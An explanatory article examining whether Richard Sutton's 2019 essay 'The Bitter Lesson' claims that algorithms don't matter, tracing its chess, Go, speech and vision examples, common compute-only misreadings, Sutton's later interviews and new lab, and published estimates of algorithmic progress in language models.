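# Does Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" say that algorithms and research ideas don't matter?

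## What Sutton's essay says

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published on his website on March 13, 2019. Sutton argues that general methods, which can use growing amounts of computation, have in the long run beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a particular problem. A good part of the essay is advice about what kind of algorithm to look for, which is hard to reconcile with the common compute-only reading that hardware and scale drive AI progress and algorithms do not matter.

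It would be odd for Sutton to think that algorithms and research ideas don't matter. The computing society ACM gave him and Andrew Barto the 2024 Turing Award for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act better from a reward signal that measures how good its behaviour was (ACM, 2025). ACM names an algorithm, temporal difference learning, as their most important contribution.

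An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a calculation. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Search means working through possible courses of action and comparing where they lead, as a chess player does when thinking a few moves ahead. Learning means using data or experience to adjust a system's internal numbers until it performs better. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text. Their developers begin with pre-training, which is broad training on large amounts of text, and then use post-training to shape the model's skills and behaviour. According to ACM, ChatGPT's post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sutton wrote his essay before ChatGPT existed and took his examples from older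 parts of the field.

### The argument

Sutton begins with the claim that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the cost halved every two years, a fixed budget would buy 32 times as much compute after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty.

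Sutton argues that most AI researchers have worked as if the compute available to their system were fixed. On that assumption, one of the few ways left to improve the system is to build in what people already know about the domain. The assumption does little harm over the length of a typical research project. Over a slightly longer period it fails badly, because far more compute becomes available and a system full of built-in human knowledge may not be able to make good use of it. For example, a hand-written table of chess openings is no better on a supercomputer than on a laptop.

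Sutton condenses the history into four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation by search and learning.

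Sutton's fourth observation covers both compute and the methods that use it. Compute gets cheaper, and search and learning turn it into better play or better recognition. In the second observation, Sutton grants that built-in knowledge works, but he objects to what happens later.

Sutton allows that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". This concession directly follows the line that compute-only readers like best, about computation being the only thing that matters in the long run. In practice, he says, the two tend to conflict, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Knowledge put in by hand also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. These are all tendencies, so a researcher who found a way to add knowledge without the complication would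 not contradict Sutton.

In 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. The essay contains no measurements. It supports the lesson with four case histories, each told in a paragraph, so much of its argument depends on what happened in those cases.

### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used massive, deep search to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In Sutton's telling, this was a defeat for the computer-chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game's special structure. He recalls them complaining that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

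"Brute force" is a poor name for what Deep Blue did. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces its basic design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each position it reaches. The minimax rule combines these scores by assuming that each player will choose the move that is best for them and carrying the scores back to the present position accordingly. Chess programs add alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that provably cannot change the choice of move. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second on chips designed for the purpose.

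Sutton himself credits "special hardware and software" for Deep Blue's 1997 win. Its developers Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give a fuller list of what contributed: a single-chip search engine, a massively parallel system, a strong emphasis on search extensions (looking further ahead along selected lines), a complex evaluation function, and effective use of a database of grandmaster games. The last two are human chess knowledge, or close to it, so Deep Blue is a less clear case of search beating knowledge than Sutton makes it sound. The win supports the claim that deep search could succeed where knowledge alone had not, but not the idea that knowledge was useless in 1997.

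### Go, and the backgammon program that came before

Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Sutton writes that researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, and that all of it proved irrelevant or worse "once search was applied effectively at scale". The word "effectively" matters because the kind of search that had won at chess did not work well in Go.

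Go is too large for minimax search. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^171, compared with 10^71 for shogi (Japanese chess), and adds that programmers struggled to find any reasonable formula for describing the board. Without such a formula there is no good evaluation function, so minimax has no reliable scores to pass back up the search tree.

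The solution, in 2006, was a new algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. In its basic form, the program plays many simulated games from the current position to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win. It then spends more of its simulations on the candidates that are doing well. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a hand-made evaluation function and lets the program search promising lines more deeply than others. Plaat, who was trained on minimax like every games researcher since the 1950s, describes the shock of a method that missed moves by design and yet played Go much better.

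Monte Carlo tree search still could not beat the best humans. That took another ten years and the addition of learning. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* lists its four components: a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, reinforcement learning, and Monte Carlo tree search. Sutton's essay picks out two ingredients from this story, search and a value function learned by self-play. (A value function predicts the eventual result from the present position. In self-play, the program's opponent is itself.)

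The learning part of AlphaGo was not new. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that AlphaGo was "in some sense" merely a scaling up of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, but he added that there was also an innovation in how the search was done.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that taught itself to judge backgammon positions by playing against itself. The difficulty is that a game lasts dozens of moves and the result comes only at the end, so the program has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Temporal difference learning handles this by comparing each prediction with the next one. After move *t* the network changes its weights *w*, the numbers that determine its output, by

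$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's estimate of the outcome at move *t*, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate made at move *k*. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the update raises the estimates for the positions that led there. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that correction fades for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

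Nothing in the formula is about backgammon. Given only the raw board, a network with 40 internal units played 200,000 games and reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games with the help of hand-crafted features. Bigger networks and longer training gave substantially better play, which is just what Sutton asks of a general method. But Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features to the self-taught network, and that version surpassed every previous program. It is a neat instance of Sutton's second observation, that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. (Sutton told Patel that TD-Gammon beat the world's best players. Tesauro's own record is a little more modest: version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.)

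Work after AlphaGo strengthens Sutton's case and also shows how much of it depends on algorithms. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program given the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge. Two decades after Deep Blue, chess programs still used human knowledge. Stockfish, a champion program of the Deep Blue type, had a hand-crafted evaluation function. AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

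AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero used its neural network to choose the few lines worth following. It still used a lot of compute, since a deep neural network needs far more arithmetic to judge one position than a hand-written formula does, and Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate the self-play games. AlphaZero needed both this compute and a better way to use it.

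### Speech recognition and computer vision

Sutton's account of speech recognition starts with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Many entrants relied on knowledge of words, of phonemes (the units of sound in a language) and of the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, based on hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker is making, each of which produces the audible signal with a certain probability. Researchers estimate the probabilities from recordings, and the computer works out which chain of states most likely produced a new recording. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.

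Sutton explains the reversal by saying that massive computation became available and that "a means was found to put it to good use". In the 1970s, that means was the hidden Markov model. Faster computers would have helped much less with a system that relied on handwritten rules about the vocal tract.

In computer vision, earlier methods looked for edges, generalized cylinders (solid shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis), or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image). Deep neural networks that use convolution outperformed them. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, so it can recognise in one corner a pattern it learned in another. It learns from examples what the filters should respond to.

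Convolution is an assumption about images that people built into neural networks. Sutton acknowledges this when he says that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The difference between a general method and built-in knowledge is therefore a matter of degree, and the essay gives no rule for where to draw the line. For example, AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Chess has no such symmetry, so Silver and colleagues left this knowledge out of the next program, AlphaZero, which was more general and still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go.

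### What Sutton tells researchers to do

One of the essay's two closing recommendations is to value general-purpose methods that keep improving as compute grows, even when it becomes very great. Sutton writes that two methods seem to scale this way without limit, search and learning. He told Patel that AI researchers once called these "weak methods", because they rely only on general principles, and reserved "strong" for systems that people had filled with knowledge.

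This is a test for algorithms. The better of two methods is the one that keeps improving as both get more compute, even if the other is ahead today. Silver and colleagues ran a small version of the test when they varied the thinking time per move. AlphaZero's search gained more from extra time than Stockfish's did because the two programs were designed differently.

Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. Instead, they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. TD-Gammon is a small example. Tesauro supplied the learning rule, and the network started with no backgammon knowledge. When he examined the trained network's weights, he found patterns resembling the features that a human expert might have designed.

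A meta-method is an algorithm, and somebody has to invent it. Temporal difference learning, Monte Carlo tree search and the hidden Markov model were all research ideas, and a laboratory that bought more hardware without any such method would follow neither recommendation. Sutton never requires a general method to be simple. He calls the winning approach to chess "simpler" than its rivals, but in 2026 he said outright that general methods may need sophisticated algorithms.

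## How the essay came to be read as "only compute matters", and Sutton's answer

Sutton had to say so because people kept attributing the opposite view to him. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He first summarized it fairly, saying that more computation and less built-in knowledge had always won. By his last paragraph, he had dropped the contrast with built-in knowledge and was arguing against the idea that "we should just use more computation and that always wins".

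### Who reads the essay this way

Some writers attribute the compute-only view to Sutton in order to reject it, while others accept it. *Compute Goes Brrr*, a November 2020 article on the data-science website KDnuggets, rejects it. The article says Sutton thinks AI progress comes mainly from growing compute "applied to simple learning and search algorithms we already have". It objects that people had to invent the mechanisms that made scaling work, such as convolution and attention (a way for a language model to weigh which other words matter to the one it is processing). It concludes that the truth lies between the extremes.

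Sutton could fully accept that objection. He never wrote that existing algorithms are enough. He ends the essay by complaining that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovering is done, and he would have little reason to worry about that if he thought the methods were finished.

Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, does believe the compute-only version. In *Bitter Economics*, Casado (2025) first describes the lesson much as Sutton might, saying that the methods that win are those that use compute most directly. In the next sentence, he presents clever algorithms, clever engineering and brute-force compute as alternatives, with compute as the best choice. He ends by saying that "on the winning path, compute overrides cleverness". Casado is interested in what this means for investors. He argues that traditional software projects struggle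 to absorb large sums, while small AI teams can turn money into working products. That may well be true of a company scaling up a method that already works, but Casado doesn't discuss where the method came from.

*The Bitterest Lesson*, posted by the start-up TypeSafe AI in September 2026, says bluntly that Sutton's lesson "states that compute beats algorithms". It accepts that order but ranks data above both and choosing the right task above all three. It illustrates Sutton's lesson with two examples: search beat hand-built chess knowledge, and neural networks beat hand-built vision features. But search and neural networks are algorithms, so these examples show algorithms beating hand-built knowledge, as Sutton claimed, rather than compute beating algorithms.

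Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* similarly attributes AlphaZero's success to "scale and computation, just as Sutton predicted". That explanation leaves out the neural network that chose which lines of play to search.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, separates a "soft" reading of the essay from a "hard" one. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers who work on language are seriously committed to the hard reading, because today's large language models (LLMs) are products of massive scale and still have serious faults that nobody knows how to fix. For example, they get facts wrong, and they fail to keep a user's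 instructions separate from other text they process.

That is an informed impression, not a survey, but it fits the examples above, where the clearest endorsement comes from an investor. A handful of articles is enough to show that Sutton's defenders didn't invent the hard reading, though not how many people hold it.

### Where the argument slips

The "only compute matters" reading comes mostly from the essay's claim that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Leveraging computation means getting something useful out of it, which takes a method. In the first half of the same sentence, Sutton describes researchers falling back on their knowledge of the domain. So he is contrasting two kinds of work on algorithms. In chess, for example, researchers can build in what they know about the game, or they can look for a procedure that plays better on a faster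 computer.

Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 on today's computer and a general-purpose program scores 40. With a thousand times more compute, the expert program scores 65 and the general one scores 90. Sutton claims that the history of AI has mostly gone like this. Both programs had the same hardware, so the final gap of 25 points is entirely due to their algorithms. If algorithms didn't matter, the two scores would have been equal all along. The compute-only reading therefore contradicts the comparison that Sutton's argument rests on.

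Casado's word "cleverness" is vague enough to cover both domain knowledge and algorithms. This lets people reason that because built-in domain knowledge loses in the long run, cleverness loses, and so algorithms must not matter either. But a grandmaster's theory of pawn structure is about chess, while the rule for temporal difference learning describes how to learn from predictions and works just as well on backgammon.

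KDnuggets points out that AlphaGo's successors became more capable while using less compute, and asks whether that contradicts the bitter lesson. These programs are a good test of the two readings, though KDnuggets draws a different conclusion from them. MuZero, the last one it considers, learned its own model of how each game worked, whereas AlphaZero relied on a simulator that had the rules built in. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi, matched the best results on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games, and used 20% less computation per search step than AlphaZero. This fits poorly with the compute-only reading but fits Sutton's claim quite well, because each program in the series handled more problems with less knowledge supplied by people. KDnuggets adds that MuZero's learned model took substantially more human development than the original AlphaGo, and this effort went into the learning method.

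Sutton's wording makes this misreading easy. He writes that "the only thing that matters" is leveraging computation, and a reader in a hurry will remember "computation" and forget "leveraging". He names the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the lesson, which makes hardware look like the main cause of progress. He hardly mentions that anyone had to invent the methods that won. In speech recognition, for example, he writes that "a means was found" without saying who found it. Most of the researchers he does mention worked on the methods that lost, and he calls their efforts a colossal waste of time. The phrase "human knowledge" is also ambiguous, because it could include knowing how to build a learning algorithm. Sutton means knowledge of the domain, but he says so only once.

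Sutton also had an older target in mind than most of his readers do. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalled that the lesson came at least as much from symbolic AI, the long effort to build intelligence out of hand-written rules. He lived through a round of that effort, and he had been giving talks on the theme for at least a year before he published the essay.

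The essay found a new audience after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and markedly better, and KDnuggets saw no major difference between them other than size. While a method stays fixed, all the visible progress comes from scale, so people reading the essay that year could easily conclude that the method never mattered. Patel told Sutton in 2025 that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models, and Sonya Huang, one of Sequoia's hosts, said that "bitter lesson" might be the phrase she hears most in meetings.

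### What Sutton has said since

In an interview published on September 26, 2025, Patel offered Sutton a narrower reading of the essay. On this reading, hand-tuning by researchers does work, but it scales much worse than compute, which grows exponentially, so researchers should look for techniques that make use of compute. Sutton answered "Yep". A one-word answer is weak evidence on its own, but the reading he agreed to is precise, and it is about which techniques to choose.

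Elsewhere in the interview, Sutton complained that deep learning has no good way to make a system generalise well. He uses "generalisation" to mean the influence that training on one situation has on behaviour in others, which can be good or bad. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, gradually adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the examples it sees. Sutton said that it does nothing to favour a solution that generalises well over one that generalises badly. In his view, when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers fiddled with it until it did. He wants algorithms that would make networks generalise well without this fiddling.

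Patel thought this underrated language models, which had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that finding a solution doesn't count as generalising when only one exists. That reply is harder to apply to Patel's example of coding, because a program can meet its specification in many ways and Patel saw models getting better at choosing the good ones. Whichever of them is right about language models, Sutton was complaining about a shortage of algorithms.

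In the same conversation he was pleased that "simple basic principles are winning the day". A simple principle can still need an elaborate algorithm, so this remark need not mean that he prefers simplicity to research. The agent Sutton described to Patel has four parts, all learned: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that tracks how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts what each action will lead to.

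In May 2026 Sutton posted a 26-word summary of the lesson. As he recalled it to Sequoia, he advises AI researchers not to let human knowledge distract them, as it often has, and to concentrate instead on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. In this version, the researchers' work is to find methods that scale.

Sutton made his plainest statement in the Sequoia episode released on August 18, 2026. When Huang asked where people go wrong with the lesson, he said, "It's not saying you don't need fancy algorithms." He said you do need them, but they should be ones that will scale with computation. Huang's co-host, Alfred Lin, suggested that the contrast was with scaling by data, and Sutton corrected him, saying the contrast was with scaling by human input. He also repeated the essay's concession about human knowledge, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should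 be friends".

Sutton is unlikely to have revised his views in these answers, because the 2019 text already recommends methods by how well they scale and asks researchers to build "meta-methods". A reader could suspect otherwise because he gave the answers six and seven years after the essay, and the last of them while promoting a company that needs new algorithms.

### Oak Lab

The company is Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former doctoral student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reported on July 14, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton had left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time. A finished language model doesn't do this, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. Huang asked whether the obstacle was algorithmic or just a matter of infrastructure and data privacy, and Javed said it was "absolutely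 an algorithmic gap".

The difficulty is called catastrophic forgetting. If a network updates all its weights after a single new example, it damages what it learned before. The first part of Sutton's two-part solution concerns the step size (the $\alpha$ in Tesauro's backgammon rule), which sets how far a weight moves at each update. Sutton wants the system to learn a separate step size for each weight instead of using one shared number. Most step sizes would be tiny, so that a new example changes only the weights it should.

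The other part keeps adding variety to the network. Training normally starts from random weights, and Sutton argues that the variety they provide gets used up as training goes on. Continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps introducing new units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests which ones are useful.

Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that Oak Lab hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts. In the podcast, the target is a trillion-parameter model on that power budget (parameters are the numbers a network learns). Javed conceded that this is impossible with current technology, because just holding that many parameters in memory would probably use more power. Sutton replied by citing Moore's law. If computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years,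 so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. Javed thinks the target is possible in five to ten years "with the right algorithms". This doesn't show that Oak Lab will succeed, but its plan applies the essay's argument that compute will keep getting cheaper, so researchers should look for methods that can use it.

### Brooks: the ingenuity has only moved

Brooks, one of Sutton's critics, argues that human ingenuity never left the systems Sutton praises. People built convolution into image networks so that the networks wouldn't have to learn from scratch that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks argues that learning this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and assemble and label huge data sets. He calls it "sleight of hand" to move the intellectual work elsewhere and then not count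 it. According to KDnuggets, the Oxford computer scientist Shimon Whiteson similarly argued that complexity makes human ingenuity more necessary.

Brooks successfully rebuts the claim that only compute matters, but much of his argument doesn't apply to Sutton's essay. Sutton wants researchers to design training regimes that work across many problems, and he had already acknowledged that modern neural networks use convolution.

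Two of Brooks's points are sound, though. First, the saving from convolution shows that an assumption about the domain can help a method scale, whereas Sutton expects such assumptions to hinder it. Second, labels are also a way of building in domain knowledge. Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would have noticed that it was red. Brooks says that teaching the network this with more labelled pictures builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly would.

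Sutton's later remark that prior knowledge can help partly answers this, but it doesn't identify which assumptions are safe. A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggests encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution meets this criterion fairly well, since a cat is still a cat in the other corner of the picture. The commenter admits that it is not at all obvious how to encode such knowledge in general.

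Brooks also attacked the essay's premise about hardware. He cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was heading from one year to twenty, and noted that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain needs 20. Casado answers the first point by arguing that AI work can be split across many processors, so available compute has kept growing as companies pack more of them into data centres. He adds that the main limit is now electrical power, which somewhat supports Brooks's point about energy use. Sutton has since adopted the brain's 20 watts as his target.

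### Do language models fit the lesson?

Rogers takes the point about data much further than Brooks could in 2019. Sutton warned researchers against building in *their* knowledge of a domain. Rogers argues that this leaves a loophole for the knowledge in the training text, which other people wrote. The examples of chess and Go misled readers here, because a program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, while every useful text needs an author. Text from another language model still depends on human writing, since that model learned from it. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge.

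She sees the old habits returning in how developers choose training data. Some now select text to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which reminds her of when programmers wrote hundreds of language patterns by hand.

Sutton largely agrees. He told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. By 2026 he had settled on calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They are a positive example because learning from the internet let developers use far more compute than before, but a negative one because the internet is finite, and he expects systems that depend on it to level off and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. The critic Gary Marcus read Sutton's doubts as a change of mind. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus sums up the essay as saying that progress has always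 come from scaling and never from hand engineering, and announces that Sutton has now "gotten off the bus". But it isn't clear that Sutton changed his mind. The essay doesn't mention language models, and his objection to them in 2025, that they contain too much human knowledge, is the same complaint he made in the essay.

Huang defended synthetic data (training examples that a computer generates) as a general method that uses computation. Sutton called it "just a big mistake". He and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulation of it, and Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Huang pointed to self-driving car companies that had trained mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed asked how many engineers had built and repaired those simulators. He thereby granted that the approach can work but objected to the human labour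 it takes. The strength of that objection depends on whether the labour keeps growing with every new task.

Sutton makes an exception for mathematics and for games like Go, where the rules are known and a system can work out the consequences of a step on its own. Rogers's argument is also weakest in those areas. It is strongest where a system has to learn about people, such as what they know and how they talk. Progress there, she says, will always need better human knowledge as well as better models. She also worries that if a company let its customer-service chatbot learn from experience on the job, customers would suffer from its mistakes.

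Neither Sutton nor Rogers expects more compute to be enough. Sutton predicts that learning from experience will win out, with a different kind of learning algorithm replacing today's language models, though this is still unconfirmed. Rogers thinks language models will go on needing people to write and select what they learn from.

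## How much algorithms have cut the computation AI needs

The history of SAT solvers suggests that hardware and scale alone don't drive AI progress. These programs search for a way to make a logical formula true, and about twenty years of better search algorithms improved them roughly as much as twenty years of better hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran modern solvers on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

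A swap like this is much harder with large language models because training even one is expensive, so researchers mostly rely on records of existing models.

### What researchers measure, and how

Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the training compute required to reach a fixed level of performance. Better training data also reduces that compute, so some researchers prefer the name "software progress". The compute efficiency gain of a new method is the training compute an old method requires divided by the training compute the new one requires for the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain.

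Suppose a developer needed 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score last year and needs only 10^23 FLOP this year. The compute efficiency gain is 10. If the developer uses 10^24 FLOP again, its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP, and the new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's method on 10^25 FLOP.

The simpler way to estimate the gain is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the least training compute known to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition and found that a model could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had used.

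The alternative is to fit a statistical model of performance against compute and date, using many AI systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from a known formula for how a language model's errors shrink as developers scale it up:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the loss that scaling can't remove. The other letters are constants. Training takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer can use extra compute to train a bigger model or to train on more text.

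To account for the date, they assume that better software works like having extra parameters and extra text, and that both extras grow at a steady rate. For text, they estimate that the last term of the formula shrinks by 0.036 a year on a logarithmic scale if *D* stays the same, and by 0.040 each time *D* grows 2.7-fold. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.9, so a year of progress was worth having about 2.5 times as much text. The same division for parameters gives 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06. Together, these central values imply that the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6, each year.

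### The record from 2012 to 2023

The 2024 study, by researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and Epoch AI (a group that tracks trends in AI), covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It compares how well they predict text from Wikipedia and from an older standard collection, the Penn Treebank. Its main result is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

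Halving every 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, and $2^{1.5}$ is about 2.8, so each year's models needed 2.8 times less compute than the previous year's for the same performance. The interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times. By comparison, Moore's law has a doubling time of two years. As a check, the researchers used the simpler method of tracking the least compute that matched GPT-2 and two other older models, and got halving times of 6 to 15 months.

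The same study contains some of the best evidence for a compute-centred view. By its estimate, better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as 22,000 times more compute would have. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are wary of the 22,000 figure because it extends a trend over nine years and no pair of models in their data shows a saving that large.

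They also estimated how much of the improvement in text prediction came from scaling and how much from better algorithms. The credit each factor gets depends on the order in which one adds them, because better algorithms may look more or less valuable on a big model than on a small one. They therefore used the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. By this measure, scaling accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. As Epoch AI explains in its summary of the paper, the scaling share covers growth in both compute and training data.

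The split varies a lot with the models compared. Algorithms get about 41% of the credit for progress between a network from 2012 and one from 2016, but only 5% between an early transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Tamay Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he prefers the explanation that algorithmic innovation continued at a steady rate, rather than slowing, while compute sped up. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who did not work on the study, said compute would keep supplying most of the progress as long as budgets rose at least fourfold a year, but algorithms could overtake it if that growth slowed.

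The finding supports the claim that compute did more than algorithms in these years, but not the claim that algorithms did nothing. It covers only pre-training.

### Newer estimates are mostly faster

Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, reviews later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Their central values are that algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3, 6 or 16 each year.

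The 2024 study estimates 3×, although updated data has widened its interval to between 1.5× and 64×. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also estimates 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete rather than on text prediction.

The 6× estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI) soon become too easy to tell new models apart, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

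$$C=k\log F+b$$

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the software. To find *k*, they compared models that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had enough data for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, times more compute.

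That answer depends heavily on *k*. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4× a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. Extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the progress in other models to software. Across the three families, the plausible values range from 1× to 50× a year.

The fastest of the three figures comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks how the least compute used to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median result is a 16× reduction per year, and another way of averaging gives about 60×. "Catch-up" means matching what an earlier model could do. That may be easier than reaching a new level of capability, since later developers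 can train on the earlier model's output.

Ho's best guess is that better algorithms, in post-training as well as pre-training, cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

A single comparison also gives evidence of fast progress, with less reliance on statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ho compares this with how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models and estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to about 30 to 3,000 times over five years. The exact number is very uncertain, but compute alone can't easily explain why the two models' scores differ.

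Post-training has also brought some large gains. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimate that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times more pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several mathematics and science tests, the improvement in early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a 10× increase in pre-training compute, though individual estimates ranged from 1× to 100×. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement.

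Only part of this gain is a saving in compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, Ho and Berg attribute about half of it to the training and half to longer thinking, which made the output 10 to 20 times longer. Developers had replaced some of the compute used in training with compute during use. But this depended on a new training method that let a model turn extra computation into better answers, which is the kind of method Sutton recommends.

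*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower figure than some other recent work. It pools four estimates to get about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. The paper is mainly about the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which does not necessarily fall as fast as the compute needed to train one.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

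All these estimates are based on little data. To include a model, researchers need its release date, its training compute and its score on a test also given to older and newer models. Developers often don't disclose the compute, and tests go out of date within a year or two. With only a handful of models at each level of performance, one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would cut the compute needed by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, in a year.

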